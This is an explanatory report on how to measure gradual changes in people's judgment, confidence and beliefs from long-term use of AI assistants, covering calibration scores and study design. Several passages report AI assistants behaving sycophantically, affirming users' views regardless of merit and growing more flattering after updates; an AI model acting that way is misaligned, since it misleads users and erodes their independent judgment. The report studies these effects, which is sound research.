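# Measuring slow drift in human judgment from long-term use of AI assistants

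## What drift in judgment means and how judgment is scored

Drift in judgment is a gradual, often unnoticed change in a person's judgment from an earlier baseline, caused by repeated use of an AI assistant. It can affect the person's confidence, their beliefs, and the quality of the decisions they make without the assistant. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, apply the idea mainly to chatbots, which hold long conversations, remember earlier ones and adapt their answers to the user.

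Suppose Ana, a loan officer at a small bank, starts using an assistant in January. She uses it every working day to summarise applicants' accounts, draft her assessments and answer her questions. Just before she starts, the bank gives her 100 old applications whose outcomes it already knows, and she decides them alone. She gets 80 right and guesses that she got 82. She also estimates a 40% chance that a new restaurant survives three years. In December she decides a new set of 100 applications alone. She gets 74 right, guesses that she got 85, and puts the restaurant's chance of survival at 55%.

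Ana's unassisted decision quality has dropped by six points, the gap between her guess and her real score has grown from two to eleven, and one of her beliefs has moved by fifteen. Any of these changes can happen without the others. Ana could have kept all her skill and grown too sure of it, or become a better lender while picking up a wrong idea about restaurants. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, argues that AI help separates things that used to change roughly together: the quality of the output, the understanding behind it, the match between confidence and accuracy, and the person's view of their own ability. Two officers can hand in identical files even if one is much better at spotting errors in them. The bank's ordinary records would not show any of this because they contain only assisted work.

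### What counts as drift

This report follows *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) in defining drift as a "gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition" that takes people to a point they would not normally have reached alone.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose that drift happens through a loop. A user's existing beliefs shape the questions they type. The user hands over some of the mental work, for instance by asking for a summary and skipping the source, and tends to trust the result. The system adapts to the user's stated and implied preferences and tends to affirm the user's views whether or not they merit it, which researchers call sycophancy. Over many rounds, they argue, the user keeps returning to some options, stops considering others, and grows more confident without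 any new information. They call this mutual shaping "entanglement". They offer it as a conjecture to be tested, and the paper contains no new data.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues divide drift into two kinds. Cognitive drift is change in a person's beliefs, in how much evidence they want before feeling sure, and in the frames they use to interpret a situation. Behavioural drift is change in how much they delegate, whether they check the output, where they look for information, and what they decide after the conversation ends. Ana's new view of restaurants would be cognitive drift, and if she has also stopped phoning applicants' suppliers, that would be behavioural drift. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect cognitive drift to contribute to behavioural drift.

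Their definition ends with a state the person would not have reached alone, so saying that someone's judgment has drifted is a causal claim. Ana's two test scores can't establish that the assistant caused the change, because the December files may have been harder, and with 100 files each time, a gap of six could easily be luck. A study therefore needs a comparison group of people who take the tests on the same schedule but don't have the assistant.

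Other effects can look like drift. One conversation can change one answer without any lasting effect, as when an AI reply in March leads Ana to refuse a loan but she returns to her old standard with the next file. A short-lived after-effect is harder to rule out. Someone who has worked with a tool for months may do badly in the first hour without it simply because their routine has been broken, and be back to normal by the end of the week. This immediate drop is the tool-removal cost, and it need not reflect lost skill. Telling it apart from lost skill requires a delayed unassisted test, which uses new items and takes place some time after the last AI use.

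Ordinary learning that would have happened without the assistant is not drift. Loan officers improve with a year of practice, and they reassess loans to restaurants when restaurants start to fail. Learning from the assistant can be drift, even when it improves judgment. Suppose the assistant's explanations have slowly made Ana better at reading a balance sheet by herself. That change is gradual, comes from AI use and moves her away from her baseline, so it meets the definition.

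Delegating to an assistant can be good judgment. If the assistant catches 95% of forged payslips and Ana catches 80%, she is right to hand that job over. People decide whether to rely on an aid by weighing their confidence in it against their confidence in themselves, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) notes from earlier research on automation and memory aids. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues list changes in delegation under behavioural drift, whether or not the changes are sensible. The quality of Ana's judgment depends more narrowly on whether she delegates the cases the assistant handles better and keeps the ones she handles better. Even sensible delegation can lead to drift later if she gets worse at spotting forgeries from lack of practice.

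Lopez-Lopez and colleagues write both that drift implies a substantial loss of agency and that it "is not inherently harmful". These claims are hard to reconcile. The second is the better starting point for measurement, because a study that can only detect harm will misclassify people whose judgment improved. The researchers worry most about drift that nobody observes, in settings where people grow more confident or quicker to act without becoming more reliable. Even accurate AI answers can cause this if their fluency leaves people feeling that they understand more than they do.

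### Accuracy and overestimation

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. Measuring it requires an outside standard, such as a known answer, an expert's rating or a later outcome. Loan outcomes take years to arrive, so the bank in the example used old files.

Overestimation is a person's estimate of their own score minus the actual score. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, give the example of a student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right when he got three. They separate this from two other errors also called overconfidence: thinking oneself better than other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The distinction matters because the errors can point in opposite directions. People tend to overestimate their own score on hard tests but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tests they tend to underestimate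 their score but believe they did better.

Moore and Healy explain the pattern with a simple model, which has an awkward consequence for the study of drift. After a test, people have only a noisy sense of how it went, so they blend that sense with what they expected beforehand:

$$\text{estimated score} = \alpha \times \text{expected score} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{gut feeling}$$

Here α is a weight between zero and one. Suppose Ana expects to score 80 on the December test, correctly senses that she scored 74, and weights the two equally. She will guess 77, an overestimate of three points, even though she can sense how she is doing as well as ever. Some overestimation therefore occurs whenever a person's accuracy falls faster than their expectations, even if accuracy fell only because the December files were harder. Only the rest of Ana's eleven-point gap would need another explanation.

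### Calibration and the Brier score

Researchers learn more when people rate their confidence in each answer than when they only guess their total score, because the individual ratings let researchers check calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person is right about 70% of the time on judgments made with 70% confidence.

The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one figure. For each judgment, take the stated probability of being right, *f*, and the result, *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Square the difference, then average over all *N* judgments:

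$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose Ana makes ten judgments, states 90% confidence in each and gets seven right. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points, the difference between her average confidence and her accuracy. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, which divided by ten judgments gives a Brier score of 0.25. If she had stated 70% each time, each right answer would have added 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for a score of 0.21. A person who answers 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so Ana's overconfidence makes her score no better than that person's, even though she is right seven times in ten.

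*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) sets out a standard way to split the Brier score into three parts. Outcome variance depends only on accuracy and equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are right. Calibration error is the squared gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over the answers. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. The Brier score is outcome variance plus calibration error minus resolution. The table shows the calculation for three ways of getting seven out of ten answers right.

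| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 20 points | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on five (all right), 50% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The person in the last row has the same accuracy and average confidence as the person in the second row, but has a fair idea of which answers to trust. In this example, that improves the score more than removing the 20 points of overconfidence would.

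When measuring drift, the components of the Brier score matter more than the total. If someone with perfect calibration and no resolution falls from 80% to 70% accuracy, their Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.21 only because they know less. A worse score after a year of AI use could mean lost skill, misplaced confidence, or a weaker sense of which answers to doubt, and each would call for a different remedy.

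### Telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones

Fleming and Lau call this last ability metacognitive sensitivity, and show that someone can have excellent sensitivity but terrible calibration. Their example is a quiz-taker who gets 60% of questions right and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so she needs only to learn that when she says 80%, she is probably wrong. Until she does, her Brier score is about 0.26, worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying 60% every time.

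One common index of sensitivity is how often a randomly chosen right answer from a person carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the person's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, and 100% means it distinguishes them perfectly. Because this index changes with accuracy, Fleming and Lau recommend using the ratio of a person's sensitivity to the best anyone could achieve at the same level of performance, which they call metacognitive efficiency.

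Even the corrected measures have limits that matter for long-run studies. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) ran the same tests on 17 measures, using existing datasets. All 17 detected the loss of sensitivity when Rahnev artificially corrupted some of the confidence ratings. But many still depended strongly on task performance, and most had poor test–retest reliability, meaning that the same person could get quite different scores on separate occasions. The retest figures come from a single dataset of 70 people. The measures also detected corruption much less well in short tests. Corrupting 2% of the answers moved the average measure by about one standard deviation with 400 answers per score, but by only a third of one with 50. A change in one person's measured sensitivity from January to December is therefore weak evidence of a real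 change, while averages over many people are more reliable.

A single question such as "how good are you at judging loans, from 1 to 10?" is weaker still, because one rating cannot separate reluctance to give oneself a low mark from blindness to one's mistakes. Fleming and Lau point out that either could produce a large gap between the rating and actual performance.

Beliefs need graded scores as well. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) notes that people can hold a belief more or less strongly after an AI response without switching sides. If the bank had asked Ana only a yes-or-no question about whether she would lend to restaurants, it might have recorded no change while her estimate moved from 40% to 55%. The Brier score also applies to beliefs that have a checkable answer. Moral and political beliefs often have no agreed answer, and in those cases a study can report how far people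 moved but not whether they got better or worse.

### Confidence in the answer and confidence in oneself

Self-confidence here means confidence in one's own unassisted ability, as distinct from trust in the AI or confidence in an answer produced with it. Ana could grow more confident in the assessments she files with AI help while growing less confident that she could write one alone.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, found that two of these moved in opposite directions. They had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a chatbot and rate, after every exchange, how confident they were of completing the task on their own and how far they trusted the model to support them. On a seven-point scale, self-confidence fell by about 0.12 points per exchange and trust rose by about 0.11. By the end, 27.5% of the writers had lost at least two points of self-confidence and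 only 4% had gained as many. These changes happened within one session, with a median writing time of 23 minutes, so they are not slow drift. The study had no comparison group writing without the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the fall in self-confidence came from writing the essay itself. Although trust rose as self-confidence fell during the session, writers who trusted the model more also tended to have more self-confidence, so a researcher cannot infer one from the other.

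Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without AI advice, and the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This seems to be the reverse of what Park and colleagues found, but the wording of the questions may explain the difference. Park and colleagues asked people about doing the task on their own. Colombatto and colleagues asked how confident people had been in planning the event, and those who had advice may well have reported their confidence in a plan made with the AI's help.

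Confidence in the AI and confidence in one's own ability could plausibly diverge over longer periods. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), on students' professional emails, argues that when a delegated email gets a warm reply, the student learns that the system writes good emails but learns nothing about their own ability. A survey of 319 knowledge workers, summarised in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking* (2026), also measured a third kind of confidence, in one's ability to evaluate the AI's output. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves or in their ability to evaluate its output reported more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves and found that the share confident they could check solutions to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then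 fell to 68.1%.

The same people can therefore show a rise, a fall or no change when the question doesn't specify whether they are working with the assistant or without it.

### Why people miss their own drift

The obvious way to find out whether Ana has changed would be to ask her. Her answer would not be worth much.

One reason is that people misremember their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, had people read a text that agreed or disagreed with their beliefs, report what they now believed, and then try to recall what they had believed at the start. Their recollections leaned towards their current beliefs. Someone whose view has moved by fifteen points may sincerely remember having always held something close to the new view. The study used written texts, not chatbots, but the memory error doesn't seem specific to that format.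 A baseline therefore has to be recorded before AI use begins, since people can't reliably reconstruct it from memory afterwards.

People also lose track of what they contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well participants remembered whether ideas and written elaborations had come from them or from an AI. Participants overestimated their memory by about 12% for ideas and 6% for elaborations, and their self-ratings for ideas had no significant relation to their actual accuracy. A person who mistakes the AI's ideas for their own has little reason to suspect that their unaided work has changed.

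Ana also loses feedback on her own judgment. She used to hear about some of her own mistakes, but now the feedback she gets is on work she did with the assistant. Koch argues that people who base their confidence on AI-assisted output lose the signal they would need to judge how far their independent performance has slipped.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe the problem in terms of metacognition, people's knowledge and management of their own thinking. Psychologists divide it into monitoring, which is keeping track of how sure one is and how well one understands, and control, which is using that sense to decide whether to search further, check, or stop and act. A smooth, agreeable answer makes people feel that they have understood and don't need to check, so they skip the check that might have exposed an error. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect lower standards of checking to spread through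 families and workplaces, even to people who do not use AI. If they are right, Ana's colleagues are a poor standard for judging her own checking, and would also make a poor comparison group in a study.

### The kinds of long-term effect

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines longitudinal effects as impacts that grow more pronounced, or only appear, with longer use. It sorts them into socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical risks. Of these, the cognitive and epistemic risks concern judgment.

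The cognitive group has two entries. One is deskilling: people hand reasoning and memory to the AI, and the unused skill withers in a way that no single session can reveal. The other is over-reliance, in which trust comes loose from the system's actual competence as use becomes habit. The epistemic group, about beliefs, has four:

- delusional reinforcement, in which a sycophantic system helps to entrench a distorted belief as the conversation history grows
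- ideological convergence, a slow movement of political or moral views, possibly across whole populations
- distributed persuasion, pressure spread so thinly over many sessions that a test of any one session would miss it
- value and goal drift, a change in what the person wants in the first place

This list covers only risks, so it leaves out improvements, such as an officer becoming a better judge of balance sheets. The evidence for the entries is also uneven. For deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues cite, among other work, a 2008 study of people using satellite navigation. For distributed persuasion, they cite a single 2026 paper, which they elsewhere count as research on manipulation visible within a session. Researchers have studied the short-run effect of distributed persuasion, but the long-run effect is still an inference.

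## How a study can separate drift from noise, practice and changing conditions

The study would need a comparison group to show whether the assistant caused Ana's six-point fall, and it would have to last long enough for drift to appear. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), studies of AI-assisted decisions usually take place in a single session and measure accuracy and trust straight afterwards, so they can't show whether any effect lasts. Longer trials often don't address change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice and found only 51 that dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

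### Lasting skill and present help

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a way to test tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. The proposal is based on two quantities that apply equally well to loans.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference that earlier practice makes to later unassisted performance. One group practises with the AI and another practises in some other way. Both groups then take a delayed unassisted test, and the ETE is the gap between their average scores:

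$$\text{ETE}(c,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{\text{delayed}}(c)-Y^{\text{delayed}}(k)\right]$$

Here *Y* is a person's score, *c* is practice with the AI, *k* is the comparison activity, and 𝔼 is the average over people and test items. Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, with later follow-ups for tools that people use for months.

Tool-removal cost (TRC) is the difference that the tool makes right now to people who have already practised with it:

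$$\text{TRC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{\text{now}}(c,\text{tool on})-Y^{\text{now}}(c,\text{tool off})\right]$$

Trattner gives a made-up example in which people who practised with AI score 20 points lower when the tool is switched off (the tool-removal cost). On the delayed test, they and the people who practised without AI both score 70%, while people who did no extra practice score 60%. The ETE is therefore zero against unaided practice and plus ten against no practice. Despite the tool-removal cost, the AI users learned as much as the people who practised without it.

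Wang and Baiocchi's definitions show why this can happen. Their "skilling effect" compares people who have just lost the assistant with people who never had it, and a negative value suggests lost skill. Their "global effect" compares people who have had the assistant throughout with people who never had it. Subtracting one from the other cancels the people who never had it:

$$\text{tool-removal cost}=\text{global effect}-\text{skilling effect}$$

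Suppose loan officers who have never used an assistant score 80. If long-term users score 90 with the assistant and 80 without it, removing it lowers their scores by ten points, but they have lost no skill. If they score 84 with it and 74 without it, the drop is still ten points, but their unassisted score is six points below that of officers who never used one. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by testing officers who have never used an assistant.

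Researchers measure the skilling effect when they take the tool away, so the disruption to people's routines can make it negative even if they have lost no skill. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people lose the assistant partway through. Researchers could keep comparing those people with the never-assisted group for the rest of the trial. A gap that lasts for months would be good evidence of lost skill, but one that closes could mean either that people got over the disruption or that they relearned a skill they had lost.

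A negative ETE means that AI users ended up behind people who practised alone. They may have got worse, or they may only have improved more slowly. To tell which, researchers need comparable tests from before and after, as well as the comparison group.

### Why a before-and-after fall shows little

The best-known field evidence for lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. In a study at several centres, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection rates. The study covered only nineteen doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the scope. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor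 the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Most of these objections would matter much less if a similar group of doctors had worked through the same months without AI. A change in the patients or the workload would have affected both groups, so the difference between them would have been a fairer estimate of the AI's effect. The study had no such group, so the six-point fall is a reason to run a better study.

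A before-and-after comparison can also hide harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who never requested help improved substantially between the two unassisted phases. An AI user whose score stayed level would therefore look unaffected, despite missing the improvement that others made. In the last phase, people who had requested help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to request help, and weaker solvers may have done so more often, so this gap isn't a reliable estimate of harm either. Random assignment removes that problem by making the groups alike on average before anyone uses the AI.

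A comparison group and random assignment still leave several ways to get the wrong answer.

### Practice on the test

People do better on a test when they have taken it before. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for producing test questions, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the same questions and 0.22 to 0.23 when they get a different version. If the new version changes only surface details, such as the names in a loan file, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions. Gains can still be noticeable after several years.

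If officers' scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a gain of 0.22 standard deviations is about two points, which could cancel most of a three-point loss.

The main remedy for practice effects is a comparison group that takes the same tests on the same dates, so that researchers can subtract its gain. Researchers can also give warm-up tests before the baseline to reduce later practice gains. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, a study of patients followed after surgery, notes that gains are largest between the first and second tests and level off after about three or four. Giving Ana two or three warm-up tests in December would make her January score a better baseline.

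New questions also help with practice effects, but they may not eliminate them. In *Auto-Global Examination of Mental State (Auto-GEMS)*, 73 people repeated the same version of a cognitive test within four weeks, and their average score rose from 78.48 to 80.67. Another 39 people took a parallel version the second time and showed no evidence of a gain, though a modest gain could easily go undetected in a group that small.

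### Tests of unequal difficulty

If the study uses new questions in December, the December files may be harder than the January ones. A four-point difference in difficulty would make every officer seem to have lost four points, whether or not they used an assistant.

Rotating the sets cancels out differences in their difficulty. Half the officers in each group decide set A in January and set B in December, and the other half do the reverse. If set B is four points harder, difficulty alone lowers the first half's scores by four points and raises the second half's by four, so its average effect is zero. Trattner recommends this kind of rotation and warns that a difference in scores between two sets of unknown difficulty does not measure learning or loss of skill.

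If a comparison group takes the same test sets, differences in the sets' difficulty won't bias the difference between groups. Rotating the order of the sets is still useful because it lets researchers tell whether the AI users declined or just improved less than the others.

### Fatigue

Trattner's data show how the order of a test can make its results hard to interpret. In a study of 552 US adults judging health claims, two groups used AI, and after practice they took a short test of eight new claims. AI was available for only the first four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% with AI to 69.2% without it in one group, and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other.

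These large gaps may not reflect how much performance drops when the tool is removed, because the unassisted claims always came last. By then, people may have been tired, which would exaggerate the tool's contribution, or may have learned something from the assisted claims, which would hide some of it. Shuffling the claims did not help, because the unassisted ones still came last. Trattner therefore does not treat the gaps as estimates of that drop, and recommends deciding at random whether the tool is available for each item. Comparing people only on their first item avoids any carry-over from earlier ones.

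### Dropout

People who leave a long study may differ from people who stay. Suppose 100 officers use an assistant for a year, 20 of them lose 15 points each, and the other 80 don't change. The true average change is −3 points. If half of the 20 find the final test discouraging and skip it, the average change among the 90 who remain is −1.7 points, which understates the true change by almost half.

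Dropout can bias the comparison even when it is equal in both groups, because different kinds of people may leave each one. Trattner recommends estimating the effect on everyone who was randomized, including those who never came back. Researchers should report how many people each group lost, fill in the missing scores under stated assumptions, and show how the result changes if the missing people did worse than expected. In the health-claims study, 474 of the 552 participants returned after a median of eight days, and a year-long study would probably lose more.

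Dropout is a particular problem when researchers ask people to give up AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which programmers submitted tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. A growing number of programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It concluded that the results were not a reliable measure of how much AI speeds programmers up.

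A study of drift would face the same refusals that METR met when measuring productivity. The people least willing to stop using AI may be the ones whose judgment has changed most. METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay would also help a study of drift, but a short experiment can't capture a slow change.

### Hidden AI use during unassisted tests

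People may use AI in a test meant to be unassisted, and habitual users seem the most likely to. Suppose officers in the AI group would score 70% alone, the assistant scores 95%, and 8% of the group secretly copy its answers. The group's average rises by 0.08 × 25, or two points. If nobody in the comparison group cheats, a three-point loss will look like a one-point loss.

The 8% comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of AI-written answers in a short online survey. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants recruited through Prolific, a platform used mainly by academics, and 83.7% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. The main signs were copying survey text, pasting text from elsewhere, and admitting to AI use when asked. They could not confirm who had used AI. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also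 had closely related internet addresses, so coordinated fraud may explain part of the gap between platforms.

Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked. That difference is too small to show that asking works. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting but still estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless or irrelevant answers. They recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI use.

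These checks suit written answers, but they would miss Ana reading "refuse" off her phone and clicking a button. An important test of judgment should therefore take place in a supervised room. If it has to be online, researchers can ask for a written reason with each decision, so that there are keystrokes to check. They should report results with and without the flagged participants, because removing them can make the randomly assigned groups less alike. Xu and Malkin collected their data in mid-2025, before AI agents that can fill in a web page by themselves were generally available, so their detection rates may be out of date.

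### Changes in how people use a rating scale

A person's rating can change for a different reason than the researcher assumes. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes someone who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, suffered a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the unchanged chronic pain at 5 because their idea of severe pain had shifted. Quality-of-life researchers call this recalibration, which *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* defines as a change in the respondent's internal standard of measurement.

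AI use could plausibly do the same to ratings of ability. After a year of reading polished assessments, Ana might rate her own writing at 5 where she used to say 7, even if it is as good as before. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, the share of participants confident that they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 72.7% as they consulted AI more. The ratings alone can't show whether they lost ability, noticed limits that were always there, or started to hold themselves to a higher standard.

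There is a statistical check for questionnaires with several questions about the same thing. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* applies it in steps:

1. Fit a model in which the same questions measure the same underlying quality at both dates. If it fits badly, people have come to understand the topic differently.
2. Require each question to be equally strongly tied to that quality at both dates. If the fit gets worse, some questions have become more or less important to it.
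3. Require the points at which people move from one answer to the next, such as from "fairly" to "very", to be the same at both dates. If the fit gets worse, people have recalibrated.

The check finds questions whose answers have shifted differently from the rest. If Ana began rating herself more harshly by the same amount on every question, the check would miss it, and the researchers would mistake this for a real fall in self-confidence.

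It is safer to ask how likely a particular loan decision is to be right, because researchers can check the answer against the outcome. Trattner warns that researchers must explicitly ask for a probability. Relabeling a slider that runs from "guessing" to "certain" with a scale from 0 to 1 does not turn the responses into probabilities.

### Updates to the assistant during the study

A study that lasts a year may not test the same assistant throughout. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured bias in language models that decided whether to invest in start-ups, then tried to repeat the measurement a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between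 zero and six months' notice of changes, too little for a year-long study.

An assistant's behaviour can change within months or even days. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test run twice on ChatGPT-5, under the same model name, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months. Using a version that the provider describes as fixed only partly protects a study from such changes. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found shifts of more than ten percentage points within days under such a version, possibly because the provider had changed a safety filter around the model.

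Suppose Ana's assistant becomes more flattering in June and her overconfidence grows in the autumn. The cause could be all ten months of use or only the four months since the assistant changed. A comparison group without an assistant would show that the assistant had an effect, but not which version caused it.

Researchers can avoid this by running a copy of a model on their own computers, where no provider can alter it, but participants then use something different from the product everyone else has. Otherwise, researchers can send the assistant the same prompts every week and save the dated replies. They should look at several behaviours separately. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, a change that a single summary score could have hidden. Once a product is on the market, its developer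 can also keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version.

### Length of use, start date and calendar date

Many people have already used assistants for years, so it is tempting to skip the experiment and compare long-term users with newer ones. But long-term users also started earlier, and early starters may be a different kind of person. Following the same people over time doesn't solve this, because the world changes while they use the assistant. Three dates and durations are involved, and any two of them fix the third:

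$$\text{length of use}=\text{calendar date}-\text{start date}$$

Suppose unassisted scores fall by half a point with each month of use. An officer who started using the assistant in January scores 80 that month and 77 in July, while an officer who starts in July scores 80 in July. Two explanations fit these scores equally well. Either using the assistant lowers scores by half a point a month, or the assistant has no effect, the files get half a point harder each month, and each month's new starters are half a point better than the previous month's. Both explanations predict the same score for every officer in every month, so more data of the same kind cannot show which is right.

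The algebra is short. Let *L*, *C* and *S* be length of use, calendar date and start date, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be their effects per month. For any number *m*,

$$(a+m)L+(b-m)C+(c+m)S=aL+bC+cS+m(L-C+S)$$

and the last bracket is always zero. Researchers can therefore add any amount to the effect of length of use, as long as they adjust the other two to match. Demographers have the same difficulty with age, year and year of birth. As *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains, the data can't separate the straight-line parts of the three effects, but they can separate the bends. If every group of starters declines quickly for three months and then more slowly, whatever month they began, the bend at three months belongs to length of use.

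Slow, steady drift is hard to study with observational data because it is close to a straight line, and these data reveal sudden changes better than gradual ones.

Extra assumptions can fill the gap. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, works through the same arithmetic for how answering a survey repeatedly changes people's answers. One option is to assume that the effect stops growing after a certain time. Another is to check whether early and late starters differ, using questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the start date, such as fixed facts about people's past. A third is to assume a limit on how much the two groups could differ, which gives a range for the effect. The data can't fully test the first assumption, because an effect that shows no bends over time might have stopped growing or be growing steadily.

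If everyone takes their first test in the month they start using AI, length of use and number of tests taken rise together, and no analysis can separate drift from the effect of practice. Researchers can avoid this by testing some people for the first time after they have used the assistant for six months. At that point, they have used it for as long as the others but have had no practice on the test.

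People who never adopt the assistant also help, because they show how scores change over calendar time without it. This only works if adopters would have followed the same trend without the assistant, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) describes how, if everyone eventually adopts, a common analysis that also allows for changes before adoption can't determine how the effect changes over time. Researchers can still compare adopters with people who haven't yet adopted if they assume that people don't change in anticipation of getting the assistant, but only for dates when some people are still waiting.

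Choosing start dates at random is the best solution, because early and late starters then have the same ability on average and start date itself should have no effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order and planting known errors in their work to see who catches them. It suggests randomizing whole clusters of teams, so that those with the tool have less influence on those still waiting. Wang and Baiocchi's design also randomizes stopping dates, and keeps some people on the assistant and others off it for the whole study. But it splits participants among many schedules, which leaves fewer people for each comparison.

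### How many people and how many questions

A well-designed study can still be too small. Suppose researchers want to detect a three-point difference, in either direction, between the change in accuracy of officers with an assistant and that of officers without one. They want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Each officer answers 20 questions in January and 20 new ones in December. Accuracy starts at 70%, and true changes vary between officers with a standard deviation of five points.

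1. A single answer that is right 70% of the time has a variance of 70 × 30 = 2,100, in squared percentage points. Averaging over 20 questions reduces this to 105, so luck alone moves one person's score by about ten points.
2. A change is the difference between two scores, so its variance from luck is 2 × 105 = 210.
3. True differences between people add 5² = 25, for a total of 235.
4. The number of people needed in each group is

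$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.842)^2\times 235}{3^2}\approx 410$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection.

With four questions each time, the variance of one score is 525. The variance of the change is 2 × 525 + 25 = 1,075, and each group needs about 1,875 people. With 100 questions, 117 people per group would be enough. Nearly all of the noise in a short test comes from luck on the questions, so adding questions can greatly reduce the number of people needed. The two shorter tests need a similar total number of answers, about 16,400 per group with 20 questions and 15,000 with four. The choice between them depends mainly on whether it is harder to recruit people or to get more time from each one.

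These figures are minimums. They count only people who finish, so if 80% stay to the end, the study with 20 questions has to recruit 513 per group. Officers who work in the same office influence one another, which raises the number further. The calculation also treats every question as equally hard. For these reasons, Trattner declines to give a standard sample size and recommends simulating the planned study with realistic differences between people and between questions. Adding people can't fully make up for using very few questions, because four loan files may not be typical.

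If a study is too small, finding no significant difference does not show that there is no drift. When Trattner's participants returned to judge sixteen new claims, the study could neither detect a difference between the two AI groups nor rule out one of five points. To claim that an assistant leaves judgment unchanged, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest change they would ignore, then show that the whole plausible range of change falls within that limit.

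### What each design can show

Mitchell and colleagues note that random assignment isolates causes, but that people who know they are being watched may use a chatbot differently, and that most such studies last only weeks. Records of ordinary use cover far more people and capture more natural behaviour, but they can't establish causes, and companies keep most of them private.

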